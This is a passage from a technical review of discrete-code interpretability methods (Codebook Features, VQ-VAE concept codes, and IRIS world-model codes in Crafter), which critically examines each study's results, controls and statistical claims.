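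The codes do not match the states one to one. Each state has codes in several MLPs, and anyone who wants to control the output has to change them together. In later layers, some codes also covered several states. Those states tended to have similar next digits, so the codes probably represented the prediction rather than the current state. One code responded to the digits 4, 8, 9 whether the machine was in state 48 or state 89. The researchers could find no pattern in some other codes.

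Codebook collapse was also severe. Each codebook had 10,000 entries, but the four MLPs used only 11, 1,027, 943 and 247 of them. The first MLP used so few because it runs in parallel with the first attention layer, so it receives only the current token and has only ten digits to tell apart. Tamkin and colleagues found that starting with fewer codes made accuracy worse, so the extra codes seem to help during training.

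### The price in a real language model

The larger language model was Pythia, with 410 million parameters, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles. Loss here is the cross-entropy in nats per token:

| Model | Loss | Next-token accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.52 |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44 |
| Codebooks on MLPs, split into 16 groups, k = 64 | 2.57 | 48.46 |
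| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.75 |
| Codebooks on attention heads, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68 |
| Codebooks on MLPs, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47 |

With eight codes per head, the bottleneck raised the loss by 0.33 nats (0.48 bits) per token. That is slightly more than the increase from switching to a plain model of 160 million parameters, less than half the size. With 64 codes per head, the increase was 0.14 nats, a little under half the gap between the two plain models. Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points with eight codes, which fits the "less than 5 per cent" in the summary if that means percentage points, but the fall is 7.6 per cent of the original accuracy.

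The codebooks also make the model larger and slower. Each head's codebook has 10,000 entries of 64 numbers, so the 384 heads together need about 246 million extra weights. Generation slowed from 14.8 tokens a second to 4.6, or to 7.2 with a library for fast similarity search. The resulting network has the language ability of a 160-million-parameter model but is larger and slower than the original. Whether the codebooks are worth adding depends on how much of the network they make readable.

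Codebooks reduced performance less on simpler text than on Wikipedia. Tamkin and colleagues trained a one-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by a language model. Its loss was 1.57 without codebooks, 1.66 with eight codes per attention head, and 1.57 with 100 codes on the MLP.

### Steering by topic codes

Codebook Features interprets codes from the attention models with k = 8. It reports codes in the Wikipedia model for months after a preposition, years in the 2000s, square units and names beginning with B. Codes in the TinyStories model include ones for fire and negative emotions.

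For its causal test, Codebook Features looked for codes that represent the topic of a whole passage. The researchers selected codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some text, read other passages that activated them, and kept those that seemed to follow a topic. During generation, they switched these codes on at every token. In the milder version, each topic code replaced the active code least similar to the head's output. In the stronger version, eight copies of one topic code replaced all eight active codes in a head.

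These are the percentages of texts from the Wikipedia model that mentioned the topic:

| Topic | No steering | One code replaced | All codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Films | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Songs | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

The unsteered model continued the words "The war was fought" with text about Austria-Hungary and Serbia. With the video-game codes activated, the model described a game and its good reviews. The steered topic often appeared only after many words, where it fitted the text. The conference version of the paper, *Codebook Features* (2024), adds that codes can steer the gender of pronouns.

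All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, so each probably comes from 40 texts. The rise for video games, from one text to 30, is far too large to be chance. The rise for songs with one code replaced would be from eight texts to 13, which could well be chance.

The program that classified texts by topic only searched for listed words. The list for video games contained only "game", so an article about a football game would count as being about video games. The list for football included "player", "trophy" and "league", which fit many other sports. For the children's stories, the list for princesses had "prince" but not "princess", so the program presumably matched parts of words. In that case "king" would also match "looking" and "walking", which may be why 40 per cent of unsteered stories counted as mentioning princesses. The program used the same lists for steered and unsteered texts, so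 the increases show that the codes changed the vocabulary as intended. They are weaker evidence that the topic changed, and they don't measure quality. The paper describes the steered children's stories as often incoherent.

The stronger version also puts the model in a condition that never occurs naturally, because the similarity rule always picks eight different codes. The test had no control that replaced the same number of active codes with random ones, and it did not compare steering by codes with mentioning the topic in the prompt. That comparison matters because Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found that simple baselines steer language models better than sparse autoencoders, which learn codes from the activations of a frozen model.

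### Whether a person can read the codes

One TinyStories code was active in passages about fighting. In a sentence about two cats starting to quarrel, it was active on "quarrel" and "loudly". In another, about characters fighting over some thread, it was active on "the" but not on "fighting". Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information on a nearby token and retrieves it later through attention. If so, the code has a reasonably consistent meaning for the passage, but a reader can't identify it just from the word where the code is active. A test that scored the code word by word would count many of its activations as mistakes.

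The main numerical evidence from the Wikipedia model has a selection problem. The researchers picked codes that already seemed to follow a simple pattern, such as years beginning with 2, then wrote a search pattern for each and used its matches as the correct answers. The codes' average precision on these tests was over 30 per cent higher than that of the best neurons. The paper admits a possible slight bias towards codes but argues that searching "all 410 million neurons" for the best competitor reduces it. However, 410 million is the number of parameters. A model of this shape would normally have about 100,000 neurons in its MLPs, whereas the codebooks hold 3.84 million codes, so the researchers had far more codes than neurons to choose from.

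Nobody knows what share of the codes is readable. Tamkin and colleagues report that most codes in the one-layer models made sense to them, but many in the larger model did not. Their article for the Stanford AI Lab describes these as uninterpretable "at a glance" and leaves open whether more effort or better training would help. Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, criticise the work for relying mainly on qualitative assessments of interpretability. The criticism is fair for the language models, but not for the state machine. Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, tested codebooks in a game-playing system and found inconsistent codes.

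The steering experiment provides evidence that codes duplicate one another. The 18 video-game codes came from only four attention heads, so several codes in the same codebook had the same label. They may represent different aspects of video games, but the label doesn't distinguish them.

Even a complete list of labels might not be enough, because the network receives the sum of several codes. "Codebook Features" raises this objection with an example in which codes 1 and 2 together mean happiness, while codes 1 and 3 together mean cars. It argues in reply that choosing codes by similarity is too simple a rule to allow elaborate combinations, and that methods based on directions face the same problem.

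The reply is not very convincing, because the four-entry codebook allows such combinations. With k = 2, a vector in the upper right gets the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one in the lower right gets (1, 0) and (0, −1). The left side works the same way with (−1, 0). Suppose the network puts happy passages in the upper right and lower left, and passages about cars in the other two corners. Every code then appears equally often with both subjects, yet each pair of codes identifies the subject exactly. The similarity rule is simple, but the layers before it can move the activation anywhere. In the state machine with k = 1, this can't happen within a single codebook, which may be one reason those codes were much easier to read.

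Tamkin and colleagues agree that one code can also represent several features, and suggest larger codebooks or a variable k as remedies. Another concern is that a code, being only on or off, can't express degrees, such as how positive a review is. They answer that the network could use several codes, or different codes for different degrees. Both solutions would preserve the information but leave a reader with more codes to interpret together.

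Codebook Features also argues that hard codes prevent weak activations from carrying hidden information, since an inactive code contributes exactly zero. This is an advantage over methods that only push activations towards zero. But the language models interpreted in the paper had codebooks only on the attention heads. The MLPs still added continuous vectors to the residual stream, so someone who could read every code would still miss part of the computation.

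### Later models with built-in readability

Ferrao and colleagues restrict the network only during training, which avoids the bottleneck's drawbacks at generation. They train models to predict text both normally and with all but the k most relevant components switched off. The resulting models scored as more interpretable on several automated tests, even though their activations were less sparse overall. This weakens the case for a permanent bottleneck, although the models had only 3.6 million parameters and were trained on children's stories.

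*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the bottleneck but reduces the memory and computation that wide codebooks need. Its ParityTransformer computes each feature's vector from the feature's number instead of storing it, and any two of these vectors are nearly at right angles. It finds the active features by searching down a hierarchy instead of comparing the input with every entry. Each active feature also has a continuous strength, so the result is sparse but not a discrete code.

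The 1.3-billion-parameter model needed 6.7 times as much text as an ordinary transformer to reach about the same loss, and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training takes about eight times as long. An ordinary wide bottleneck at each layer would have taken 3.15 times as long per token. Every input to an MLP passes through the bottleneck, so the MLPs cannot receive information that bypasses it, as they can in the Wikipedia model.

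Mack and colleagues compared their model's built-in features with those of sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary transformers. Changing the model's answer on three standard tasks took fewer edits with the built-in features, and steering with them introduced the intended concept more strongly and damaged fluency less. Although the built-in features gave better control over the output, automatic descriptions of them were less accurate, scoring 0.796 against 0.859 and 0.891 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

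Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, found a similar gap between detecting a concept and naming it. His model's units take values between 0 and 1 and combine them with operations such as "A and B" or "A and not B". To make the values nearly binary, training penalises v(1 − v), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at both ends. But this penalty can also destroy the information in a unit, because

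average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − variance

where μ is the unit's average value. A unit that is 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half has μ = 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A unit stuck at 1 has a penalty of zero too. As with an encoder that always sends the same code, the training term can't tell a decisive unit from a useless one. Oskin therefore added a minimum variance for each unit.

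The resulting model predicted text as well as a conventional one, and 78 per cent of the values entering these operations in its feed-forward layers were both decisive and dependent on context. When Oskin translated the effects of these values into vocabulary, only about half corresponded to a recognisable category of words. The rest tended to be abstract.

Another option is to fix the meanings in advance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this with Steerling, a language model that builds on concept bottlenecks, in which predictions pass through a layer of human-understandable concepts. Steerling has more than a hundred thousand such concepts. Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks need no predefined list of concepts, so they can in principle reveal ones nobody thought to include, but someone then has to work out what the codes mean.

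### The Discrete Transformer

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aim to read a network's whole computation as a program. Their Discrete Transformer replaces the usual residual stream with a list of separate numbers that act like program variables. Each attention head or small MLP selects which variables to read and appends its result to the list, leaving the earlier ones unchanged. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another, and an MLP normally takes two numbers and returns one.

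Training makes the choice of what to read discrete by lowering a temperature, much as in Gumbel-softmax. The values stay continuous, so this network restricts how information is routed but doesn't limit how many bits each variable can carry.

Once the choices are fixed, Zhang and colleagues extract a Python program. For each attention head, they test whether it always copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each MLP, they use a program to search for a short formula that reproduces its outputs. They then work backwards from the network's output, replacing each variable with its formula.

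One task was to tell whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. After simplification, the extracted program was

y_t = x_t + x_{t−1} − 2 x_t x_{t−1}

The formula correctly gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for two ones, and 1 for a one and a zero. A reader can check all four cases and know that the formula is right, which is much stronger evidence than a guess at a code's meaning from examples.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number outputs. Their accuracy was 0.99 on binary addition and 0.98 on checking balanced brackets, but only 0.67 on a task involving division by three and 0.02 on one based on motion in a magnetic field. Errors were small on five further tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average. MIPS, an earlier method based on recurrent networks, can't handle those five because it has to turn the network's state into whole numbers.

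Zhang and colleagues could also influence which program the network learned. When they removed the MLPs from a network that had to find the larger of two numbers, it stopped calculating the answer and used an attention head to copy the larger one. For a simulated spring, the network normally learned

y_t = y_{t−1} − y_{t−2} + x_t

With the two previous outputs hidden, the network learned y_t = −y_{t−3} + x_t + x_{t−1}, which follows from applying the first formula twice. Both formulas are correct and readable, so knowing a correct rule for a task isn't enough to tell which rule a particular network uses.

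The benchmark left out rules that the method's formula search couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes. In the main tests, the networks had one or two layers and processed sequences of ten items. Larger networks learned redundant steps. With four layers, the program for adding two numbers ran to 78 lines, and a penalty on unnecessary outputs cut it to 22. Zhang and colleagues expect tasks that combine information from many positions to need more layers as the sequence gets longer, and they haven't tried the method on ordinary language.

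## Codes fitted to the activations of a frozen model

Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks became part of the language model and made it slower and less accurate. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged, record its activations on many texts, and fit a codebook to the recordings. Generation is then as fast and accurate as before, because the model never uses the codes. For the same reason, the codes may miss information the model uses. A codebook trained to reconstruct activations mainly captures the directions in which they vary most, but the model's output can depend on a direction in which they vary little.

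### Features with strengths, or a single code

The usual tool for describing a frozen model's activations is continuous. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has many more features than the activation has numbers, often 16 or 32 times as many. For an activation x it computes

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so h is a list of non-negative strengths, one for each feature. Each feature also has a direction, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ h_i, where the second term pushes most strengths to zero.

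An SAE might have four features pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). With λ = 0.1, its best description of the earlier vector (0.9, 0.2) is 0.85 of the first feature plus 0.15 of the second, with a squared error of 0.005. A codebook with the same four entries has a squared error of 0.05 if it uses only the most similar code, or 0.65 if it sums the two most similar codes, as Codebook Features does.

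The case for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that an activation often contains several concepts in different degrees. If each activation gets a single code, the vector (0.5, 0.45) becomes (1, 0), although its second direction is nearly as strong as its first. Single codes also describe combinations poorly, because ten independent yes-or-no properties need 1,024 codes but only ten SAE features.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* that SAEs split a concept across many features, so a reader needs an arbitrary threshold to decide, for example, whether a second feature with a strength of 0.15 counts as present. With a single code, the reader no longer has to choose a threshold, but the encoding still applies one. The vector (0.51, 0.49) gets the code (1, 0) and (0.49, 0.51) gets (0, 1), although the two vectors are almost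 the same. A larger codebook may also split a concept across several codes.

Individual MLP neurons are a simpler alternative to both methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that they describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a grammar test. Neither of the two codebook methods described next has been compared with single neurons.

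### Fitting codes to one layer or between two

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, fit 400 codes to a model's last layer with a small VQ-VAE. They initialise the codebook with encoder outputs that lie far apart and train it with the running-average update. Codes that go unused for 100 steps restart at the outputs with the largest errors. After training, they average the encoder outputs assigned to each code to get a "concept vector" and list the words assigned to that code. On news articles, one code covered baseball players such as Jeter and Ramirez, and another covered football clubs such as Arsenal and Everton.

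They tested this in 12 settings, combining four language models (BERT, RoBERTa, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5) with three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting toxic comments and sorting news by topic. They compared the codebook mainly with K-means and hierarchical clustering, which starts with every activation as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest pair. Hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours on 100,000 activations and failed beyond 200,000, where it needed 229 gigabytes of memory. With 500,000 activations, the codebook took nine minutes and used 2.5 gigabytes, while K-means took seven minutes and used 17.5 gigabytes. The codebook probably used less memory than K-means because it processed the data in small batches, which K-means can also do.

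Garg and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, use 400 codes to reconstruct the activations of a higher layer, such as the last of BERT's twelve, from those of a lower one, such as the eighth. Information in the residual stream tends to persist from one layer to the next, so codes fitted to each layer separately would describe it repeatedly. Their model, CLVQ-VAE, borrows from transcoders, which *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* describes as wider, sparser replacements for an MLP layer. During training, the model samples from the five nearest codes, with closer ones more likely to be chosen. At the temperature they use, the vector (0.9, 0.2) would be assigned its nearest code in the four-entry codebook 72 per cent of the time.

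The CLVQ-VAE's decoder also receives the lower layer's activations without quantisation. The codes are therefore not a true bottleneck, and the decoder could ignore them. But the unquantised input seems to help. Without it, the codebook vectors were more alike in eight of nine settings, and removing a code's direction did less damage in seven.

### Removing a code's direction

Both teams test whether a code matters by deleting its vector v from the activation h that represents the whole text:

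h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

Deleting (1, 0) from (0.9, 0.2) leaves (0, 0.2). Yu and colleagues then measure how much the model's confidence in its prediction changes. The codebook produced the largest change in seven of the 12 settings, mostly by small margins. The average change across all 12 was 0.339 for the codebook, 0.333 for hierarchical clustering and 0.308 for K-means. About two thirds of the gap between the codebook and K-means came from one setting, BERT on news. In a test with RoBERTa, halving or doubling the number of codes barely altered the result, so this measure is little help in choosing the number of codes.

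Yu and colleagues report no control in which they delete a random direction or the wrong code. Garg and colleagues do, although they measure the accuracy of a separate classifier trained on the activations, not the language model's own output. These are some of their results:

| Model and task | Accuracy with nothing removed, % | Random direction removed | Another code removed | Assigned code removed |
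|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 87.8 | 81.9 | 62.0 | 5.9 |
| RoBERTa, news | 72.8 | 68.8 | 28.6 | 9.9 |
| BERT, toxicity | 90.0 | 90.0 | 86.1 | 73.7 |
| Qwen, news | 88.8 | 88.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |

Deleting the assigned code had a larger effect than deleting another code in eight of nine settings, which is good evidence that the codes carry information specific to each text. But deleting the wrong code can still cause most of the drop. For RoBERTa on news it caused 70 per cent of it, probably because the codebook vectors there were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. Deleting any of them removes much of what they share. Some of the confidence change that Yu and colleagues measured may have the same cause.

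The 5.9 per cent accuracy on film reviews is far below the roughly 50 per cent that a classifier with no information about sentiment would get. The deletion therefore reversed most predictions instead of just erasing the sentiment.

The CLVQ-VAE caused the largest drop in five of the 12 settings, clustering in three, SAEs in two, and a codebook fitted to a single layer in two. On Llama and Qwen, deleting the SAE's ten strongest features had almost no effect, which Garg and colleagues attribute to the SAE splitting concepts.

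The result depends on how researchers edit the SAE, however. Yu and colleagues tested a ready-made SAE on a newer Qwen model. Deleting the average of the activations that shared a strongest feature changed confidence less than deleting a code did on all three tasks. But switching off the five strongest features directly changed confidence on toxic comments by 0.327, compared with 0.304 for deleting a code. On a Gemma model, the SAE also had the larger effect on news. The codebooks had the advantage of being trained on the task's own texts.

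These deletions are only part of a test for a causal effect. Neither team set a code to a chosen value and checked whether the output changed as expected from the code's meaning.

### What judges and readers made of the codes

Yu and colleagues asked three language models to rank the explanations from each method for 600 texts. The codebook had the best average rank in eight of the 12 settings. But the researchers instructed the judges to prefer explanations that matched the specific topic of the text, and an explanation can match the text closely without giving the reason for the model's prediction. No people took part. The researchers also did not name a code from some texts and test that name on others, or check whether several codes meant the same thing, so the codes' consistency and distinctness remain untested.

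Garg and colleagues had four language models rate explanations from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). The CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, the single-layer codebook 1.82, the SAE 1.80 and clustering 1.68, so even the best method averaged below 2 ("fair"). Automatic ratings also need a control using a model with random weights, which neither study ran. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) found that SAEs fitted to transformers with random weights often score about as well as those fitted to trained ones.

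In the CLVQ-VAE study, fourteen people looked at word clouds for 19 film reviews, without seeing the reviews, and guessed whether the model had classified each one as positive or negative. Each cloud showed the words that shared a code with the review's most influential word. The guesses were right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for clouds from hierarchical clustering. This is the most direct evidence in either study that people can read the codes, but it is limited. The readers agreed with each other almost completely, so the result depends mainly on the 19 reviews rather than the 266 guesses, and 78 per cent corresponds to about 15 reviews. The readers also had to recover only a positive or negative label, not a concept.

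Garg and colleagues used a similarly limited test of consistency, counting how often a code's words came from texts with the same label. For RoBERTa the average was 69 per cent on film reviews, where chance is 50, and 35 per cent on news, where chance is 25. Some codes were much more consistent. The word "entertainment" got code 137 in a negative review and code 73 in a positive one, and over 90 per cent of each code's words came from reviews with the corresponding label. They tested distinctness only by measuring the angles between codebook vectors, which don't show whether two codes have different meanings.

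### Looking for a known circuit

A circuit is the set of components in a network that performs a particular task. Checking whether a codebook can be used to find a circuit that researchers have already mapped is a firmer test than a judge's opinion. O'Neill (2024) tried this with GPT-2 small in *Can quantised autoencoders find and interpret circuits in language models?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Each prompt names two people, such as John and Mary, and stops just before the name of the one who receives something. If Mary is giving away a bottle of milk, the model should predict "John".

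O'Neill recorded the residual stream at the last word of each prompt and trained a VQ-VAE to give each prompt one code per layer. A decision tree, which classifies examples through a series of yes-or-no questions, then used the codes to separate 500 prompts of this kind from 500 random pieces of web text. The tree classified every test prompt correctly. When O'Neill decoded a string containing the most common code, 459 in the last layer, the ten most likely next words were all names. O'Neill then replaced that code with a random one from the web texts and concluded that it meant only that a name should come next, an uninteresting reason for the tree's success.

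In a second run, the contrasting prompts were nearly identical but introduced a third name, as in "Charlie gave a bottle of milk to". This run used only 32 codes, each describing the output of a single attention or MLP layer. The tree's accuracy was 89 per cent, and the most informative code came from attention layer 8, which contains heads from the known circuit that suppress the repeated name. O'Neill then trained further trees to predict each important code from codes in earlier layers. These trees selected six layers. By O'Neill's count, all six contain heads from the known circuit, but the method missed other parts of it.

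O'Neill estimates the probability of six correct picks by chance at 0.02 per cent, assuming that eight of 24 layers are correct. But 12 of the 24 are MLP layers, which have no attention heads. Six random picks from the 12 attention layers would all be correct 3 per cent of the time. The same procedure on the continuous activations matched the circuit less well, which is modest evidence in favour of the codes.

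A commenter objected that the accuracy meant little without a simple baseline, a comparison with an SAE and a test on different kinds of data. O'Neill agreed that the method's false positives and misses needed measuring, but rejected the charge of overfitting because the VQ-VAE had learned without labels. This answers the charge only in part, because the decision tree did use labels and the choice of contrasting prompts strongly affected the results, as the first run shows. The follow-up paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (O'Neill and Bui, 2024), switched to SAEs and turned their outputs into discrete codes.

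Replacing code 459 was a small test of causal effect, but O'Neill passed the decoded vector only through GPT-2's output layer. In the second run, O'Neill changed the output of entire attention layers and could not isolate a code. The tree's accuracy on new prompts shows that codes track the task consistently, but not that O'Neill's interpretation of any code is right. O'Neill did not properly test whether the codes were distinct, and one result is evidence against it. A classifier given a numerical summary of each prompt was right only 40 per cent of the time when predicting which of six common codes the prompt had received, so what distinguished the codes remained mostly unexplained.

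### Symbols from a video model

V-JEPA 2 is a video model that learns by predicting its own internal representation of hidden parts of a clip. It doesn't generate pixels, so people can't look at its predictions directly. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) fitted an eight-entry codebook to the frozen model's activations, using 48 clips of five activities. Each clip gave 1,568 vectors, one for each small patch of the picture over two frames. Five of the eight codes stayed in use.

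Liu then compared pairs of activities by the most common code in each clip. This was code 5 in every archery clip, and code 5 in 90 per cent of bowling clips and code 4 in the rest. Kite flying and high jump differed by the same amount. Marching differed most from archery, with code 5 in 70 per cent of clips, code 4 in 20 per cent and code 3 in 10 per cent. Liu reports that all three differences are statistically significant and argues that the activities share a code because the model represents the physics they have in common.

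The controls provide only limited support. Liu got the same code each time a clip was repeated but acknowledges that a frozen network with no randomness always does this. Random noise as input produced codes that carried no information about the activity. This shows that the codebook has no built-in preference, but not that the differences between activities are larger than chance would produce. Testing for chance differences requires shuffling the activity labels among the clips, which Liu leaves to future work.

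The published percentages give a rough idea of what shuffling the labels would show. Each activity has about ten clips, and archery and bowling differ by one clip. That clip has to land in one group or the other, so every shuffle gives a difference of the same size. For marching and archery the difference is three clips, and a shuffle would put all three in the same group about 21 per cent of the time. The published p-value for archery and bowling, 0.00012, matches a chi-squared test that counts every clip 16 times. Liu concedes that the tests treat parts of the same clip as independent observations.

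Liu ran none of the three readability tests. The stability check covered repeated runs of one clip, so it does not show whether a code keeps its meaning across clips. The experiment also did not compare the meanings of different codes or change a code to see its effect. The most common code in a clip may describe the background, since most patches contain no part of the action.

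## World-model codes in Crafter: a test that most codes failed

Some game-playing agents have a codebook inside a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. An agent with a good world model can practise inside it instead of in the real game. A person who could read the codes would know what the agent expects to happen next. Eaton and colleagues tested whether the codes in an agent called IRIS were readable and found that most had no consistent subject.

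### How IRIS learns inside its own predictions

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced IRIS, which consists of an autoencoder and a transformer. The autoencoder, a VQGAN without the discriminator, turns each 64 × 64-pixel frame into a 4 × 4 grid of codes from a codebook of 512. The grid holds at most 16 × 9 = 144 bits. The raw frame has 98,304 bits, about 680 times as many.

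The transformer receives the codes of up to 20 frames, with the player's action after each frame. It predicts the next frame's 16 codes one at a time, along with the reward and whether the game has ended. The decoder turns the predicted codes into a picture, and a third network, the policy, chooses the next action from that picture. The cycle then repeats. The policy learns only from these simulated games, while real play supplies data to improve the world model.

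Micheli and colleagues tested IRIS on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play in each. They scored it by

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

so that 1 means human level. IRIS averaged 1.046, the best result at the time for a method that doesn't search ahead before each move. Its median was only 0.289, however, so a few very good games account for much of the average.

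The bottleneck hurt its scores in weaker games such as Alien, where the autoencoder often erased the player from the picture. Using 64 codes per frame, or 576 bits, fixed the reconstructions and raised the score from 420 to 570. In BankHeist, the score rose from 53 to 283. But with 64 codes per frame, 20 frames and their actions take up 1,300 positions in the transformer instead of 340.

### The test in Crafter

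Eaton and colleagues trained an unmodified IRIS on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, and recorded 127,434 transitions, or single steps of play, from 714 episodes. For each code that IRIS used in a frame, they made a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced its selection. They used Grad-CAM, which estimates each region's importance from a network's activations and gradients, and masked the other codes to isolate one at a time.

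The researchers discarded about 90 per cent of the heatmaps because they were zero everywhere. The remaining 205,231 covered 477 of the 512 codes. Each frame has 16 codes but had only 1.6 usable heatmaps on average, so the results leave out most of what IRIS encoded.

Next, they cut the highlighted regions out of the frames, ignoring very small ones, and used ResNet50, an image network trained on ImageNet photographs, to turn each crop into a vector. A code's consistency score was the average cosine similarity between the vectors of its crops and their mean. For most codes, this score was close to the score for crops chosen at random, and it rose sharply only for the best few.

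Part of that rise may be an artefact. Each crop counts towards the mean, so a code with a single crop would score exactly 1, and codes with few crops tend to score too high. Eaton and colleagues also plotted the ten highest-scoring codes that had at least 500 crops. Only a handful formed clear clusters, and some formed several, which suggests that those codes have more than one meaning.

Looking at the crops led to a similar conclusion. One code mostly picked out stone, another grass and another water. Code 46 consistently picked out the numbers in the player's inventory. Only a handful of the 477 codes were nearly this consistent, and the crops for most of the others had no common theme.

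Code 46 may be less impressive than it looks, because it could be tied to a position on the screen rather than to the inventory. Crafter always shows the inventory in the same place, and Eaton and colleagues note that a code's heatmaps tended to highlight the same region of the frame, especially for common codes. Image tokenizers with large codebooks specialise by position in a similar way.

Codebook collapse doesn't explain the result, because even the most common code made up just over 1 per cent of those used. Meaning may instead lie in combinations of codes. Eaton and colleagues looked at codes that often appeared together, and in the two most frequent pairs each code was extremely consistent. But each pair appeared in only about 0.1 per cent of frames, and one pair, codes 344 and 424, appeared together only in a single episode, where neighbouring frames look much alike anyway.

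### How much the heatmaps prove

Eaton and colleagues blame the way the autoencoder learns. It is trained to rebuild the whole frame from all 16 codes together, and its encoder is deep enough for every output vector to depend on the entire image. Nothing therefore forces it to put a cow into one code and the grass into another. The design of IRIS supports this explanation, since its encoder includes self-attention layers, which connect distant parts of the frame directly.

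The evidence is less decisive than the explanation. Standard Grad-CAM keeps only regions that raise a score and sets the rest to zero, so an empty heatmap doesn't prove that a code is meaningless. ResNet50 was trained on photographs and may be poor at telling small pieces of pixel art apart. The random crops partly control for this, but if the network can't distinguish sand from grass, a code that tracks sand perfectly will still score like a random one. The method is also meant to detect visible objects, so it could miss a code for "it is getting dark", whose crops may have little else in common.

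The study covers one agent in one game, which is enough to refute the idea that vector quantisation always produces readable codes, but not to support the broader conclusion that quantisation alone cannot make such world models interpretable. The researchers also didn't replace a code and decode the altered frame, which would have been an easy test of causal effect because anyone can inspect the picture the decoder produces.

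*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) reports more encouraging results for IRIS in two simpler games, Breakout and Pong. Zhang trained linear probes, which predict a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. In Breakout, a probe on the transformer explained 85 per cent of the variance in the ball's horizontal position and 58 per cent in its vertical position. In Pong, probes explained 97 per cent of the variance in ball position. The transformer receives only codes and actions, so this information must have survived quantisation.

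These results are compatible with the Crafter study. A probe can combine information from many codes, so it can recover the ball's position even if no single code means "ball on the left". Discreteness made little difference. DIAMOND, a world model with continuous values, scored 81 per cent on the ball's horizontal position in Breakout.

Zhang also shifted the transformer's internal state along the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the predicted codes more, which Zhang takes as evidence that the model uses these directions. But the experiment measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the ball moved as intended. Zhang also reports no comparison with random directions, and larger shifts in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more.

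### Why discreteness does not fix meaning

The Crafter result has a more general explanation that doesn't depend on heatmaps. Let E be an encoder that turns an input x into a string of codes, and D the decoder. Now let h be any rule that swaps strings of codes for one another without merging any two. Build a new encoder that applies h after E, and a new decoder that undoes h before applying D. Then

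D′(E′(x)) = D(h⁻¹(h(E(x)))) = D(E(x))

Every reconstruction is the same as before. The KL term of a VQ-VAE is a constant, so it doesn't change either.

The simplest such rule renames the codes, which does no harm because a reader can relabel them. A rule that mixes them is worse. In the earlier cats-and-dogs example, the scrambled bit combined the animal with the time of day, so no single label fits it, although each pair of bits still has a fixed meaning.

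The argument assumes that the networks can learn h and its inverse. In practice some arrangements are easier to learn than others, and this can favour readable codes. The phoneme codes of the VQ-VAE may be an example. But any such preference comes from the network's design, the training method and the data, not from the codes being discrete.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result for continuous variables. A representation is disentangled if each of its variables tracks one factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or size. Take two independent variables z₁ and z₂, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and define

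u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new variables are also independent standard Gaussians, but each depends on both of the old ones. A decoder that first undoes the mixing generates the same data from u and v as the original decoder does from z₁ and z₂. No learning method can identify the true pair from the data alone, so the variables it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of the pairs. The theorem extends this to any set of independent variables with a probability density.

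The theorem doesn't strictly cover discrete codes, because they have no density, but the scrambled bit is a close counterpart. If all four combinations of animal and time of day are equally common, all four pairs of bits are still equally common after the scrambling, so even the distribution of the codes can't reveal the mixing.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement requires assumptions about the model and the data, but not that it is impossible in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that the random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. A readable codebook from one training run is therefore weak evidence that the same method will produce another.

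### A codebook for each dimension

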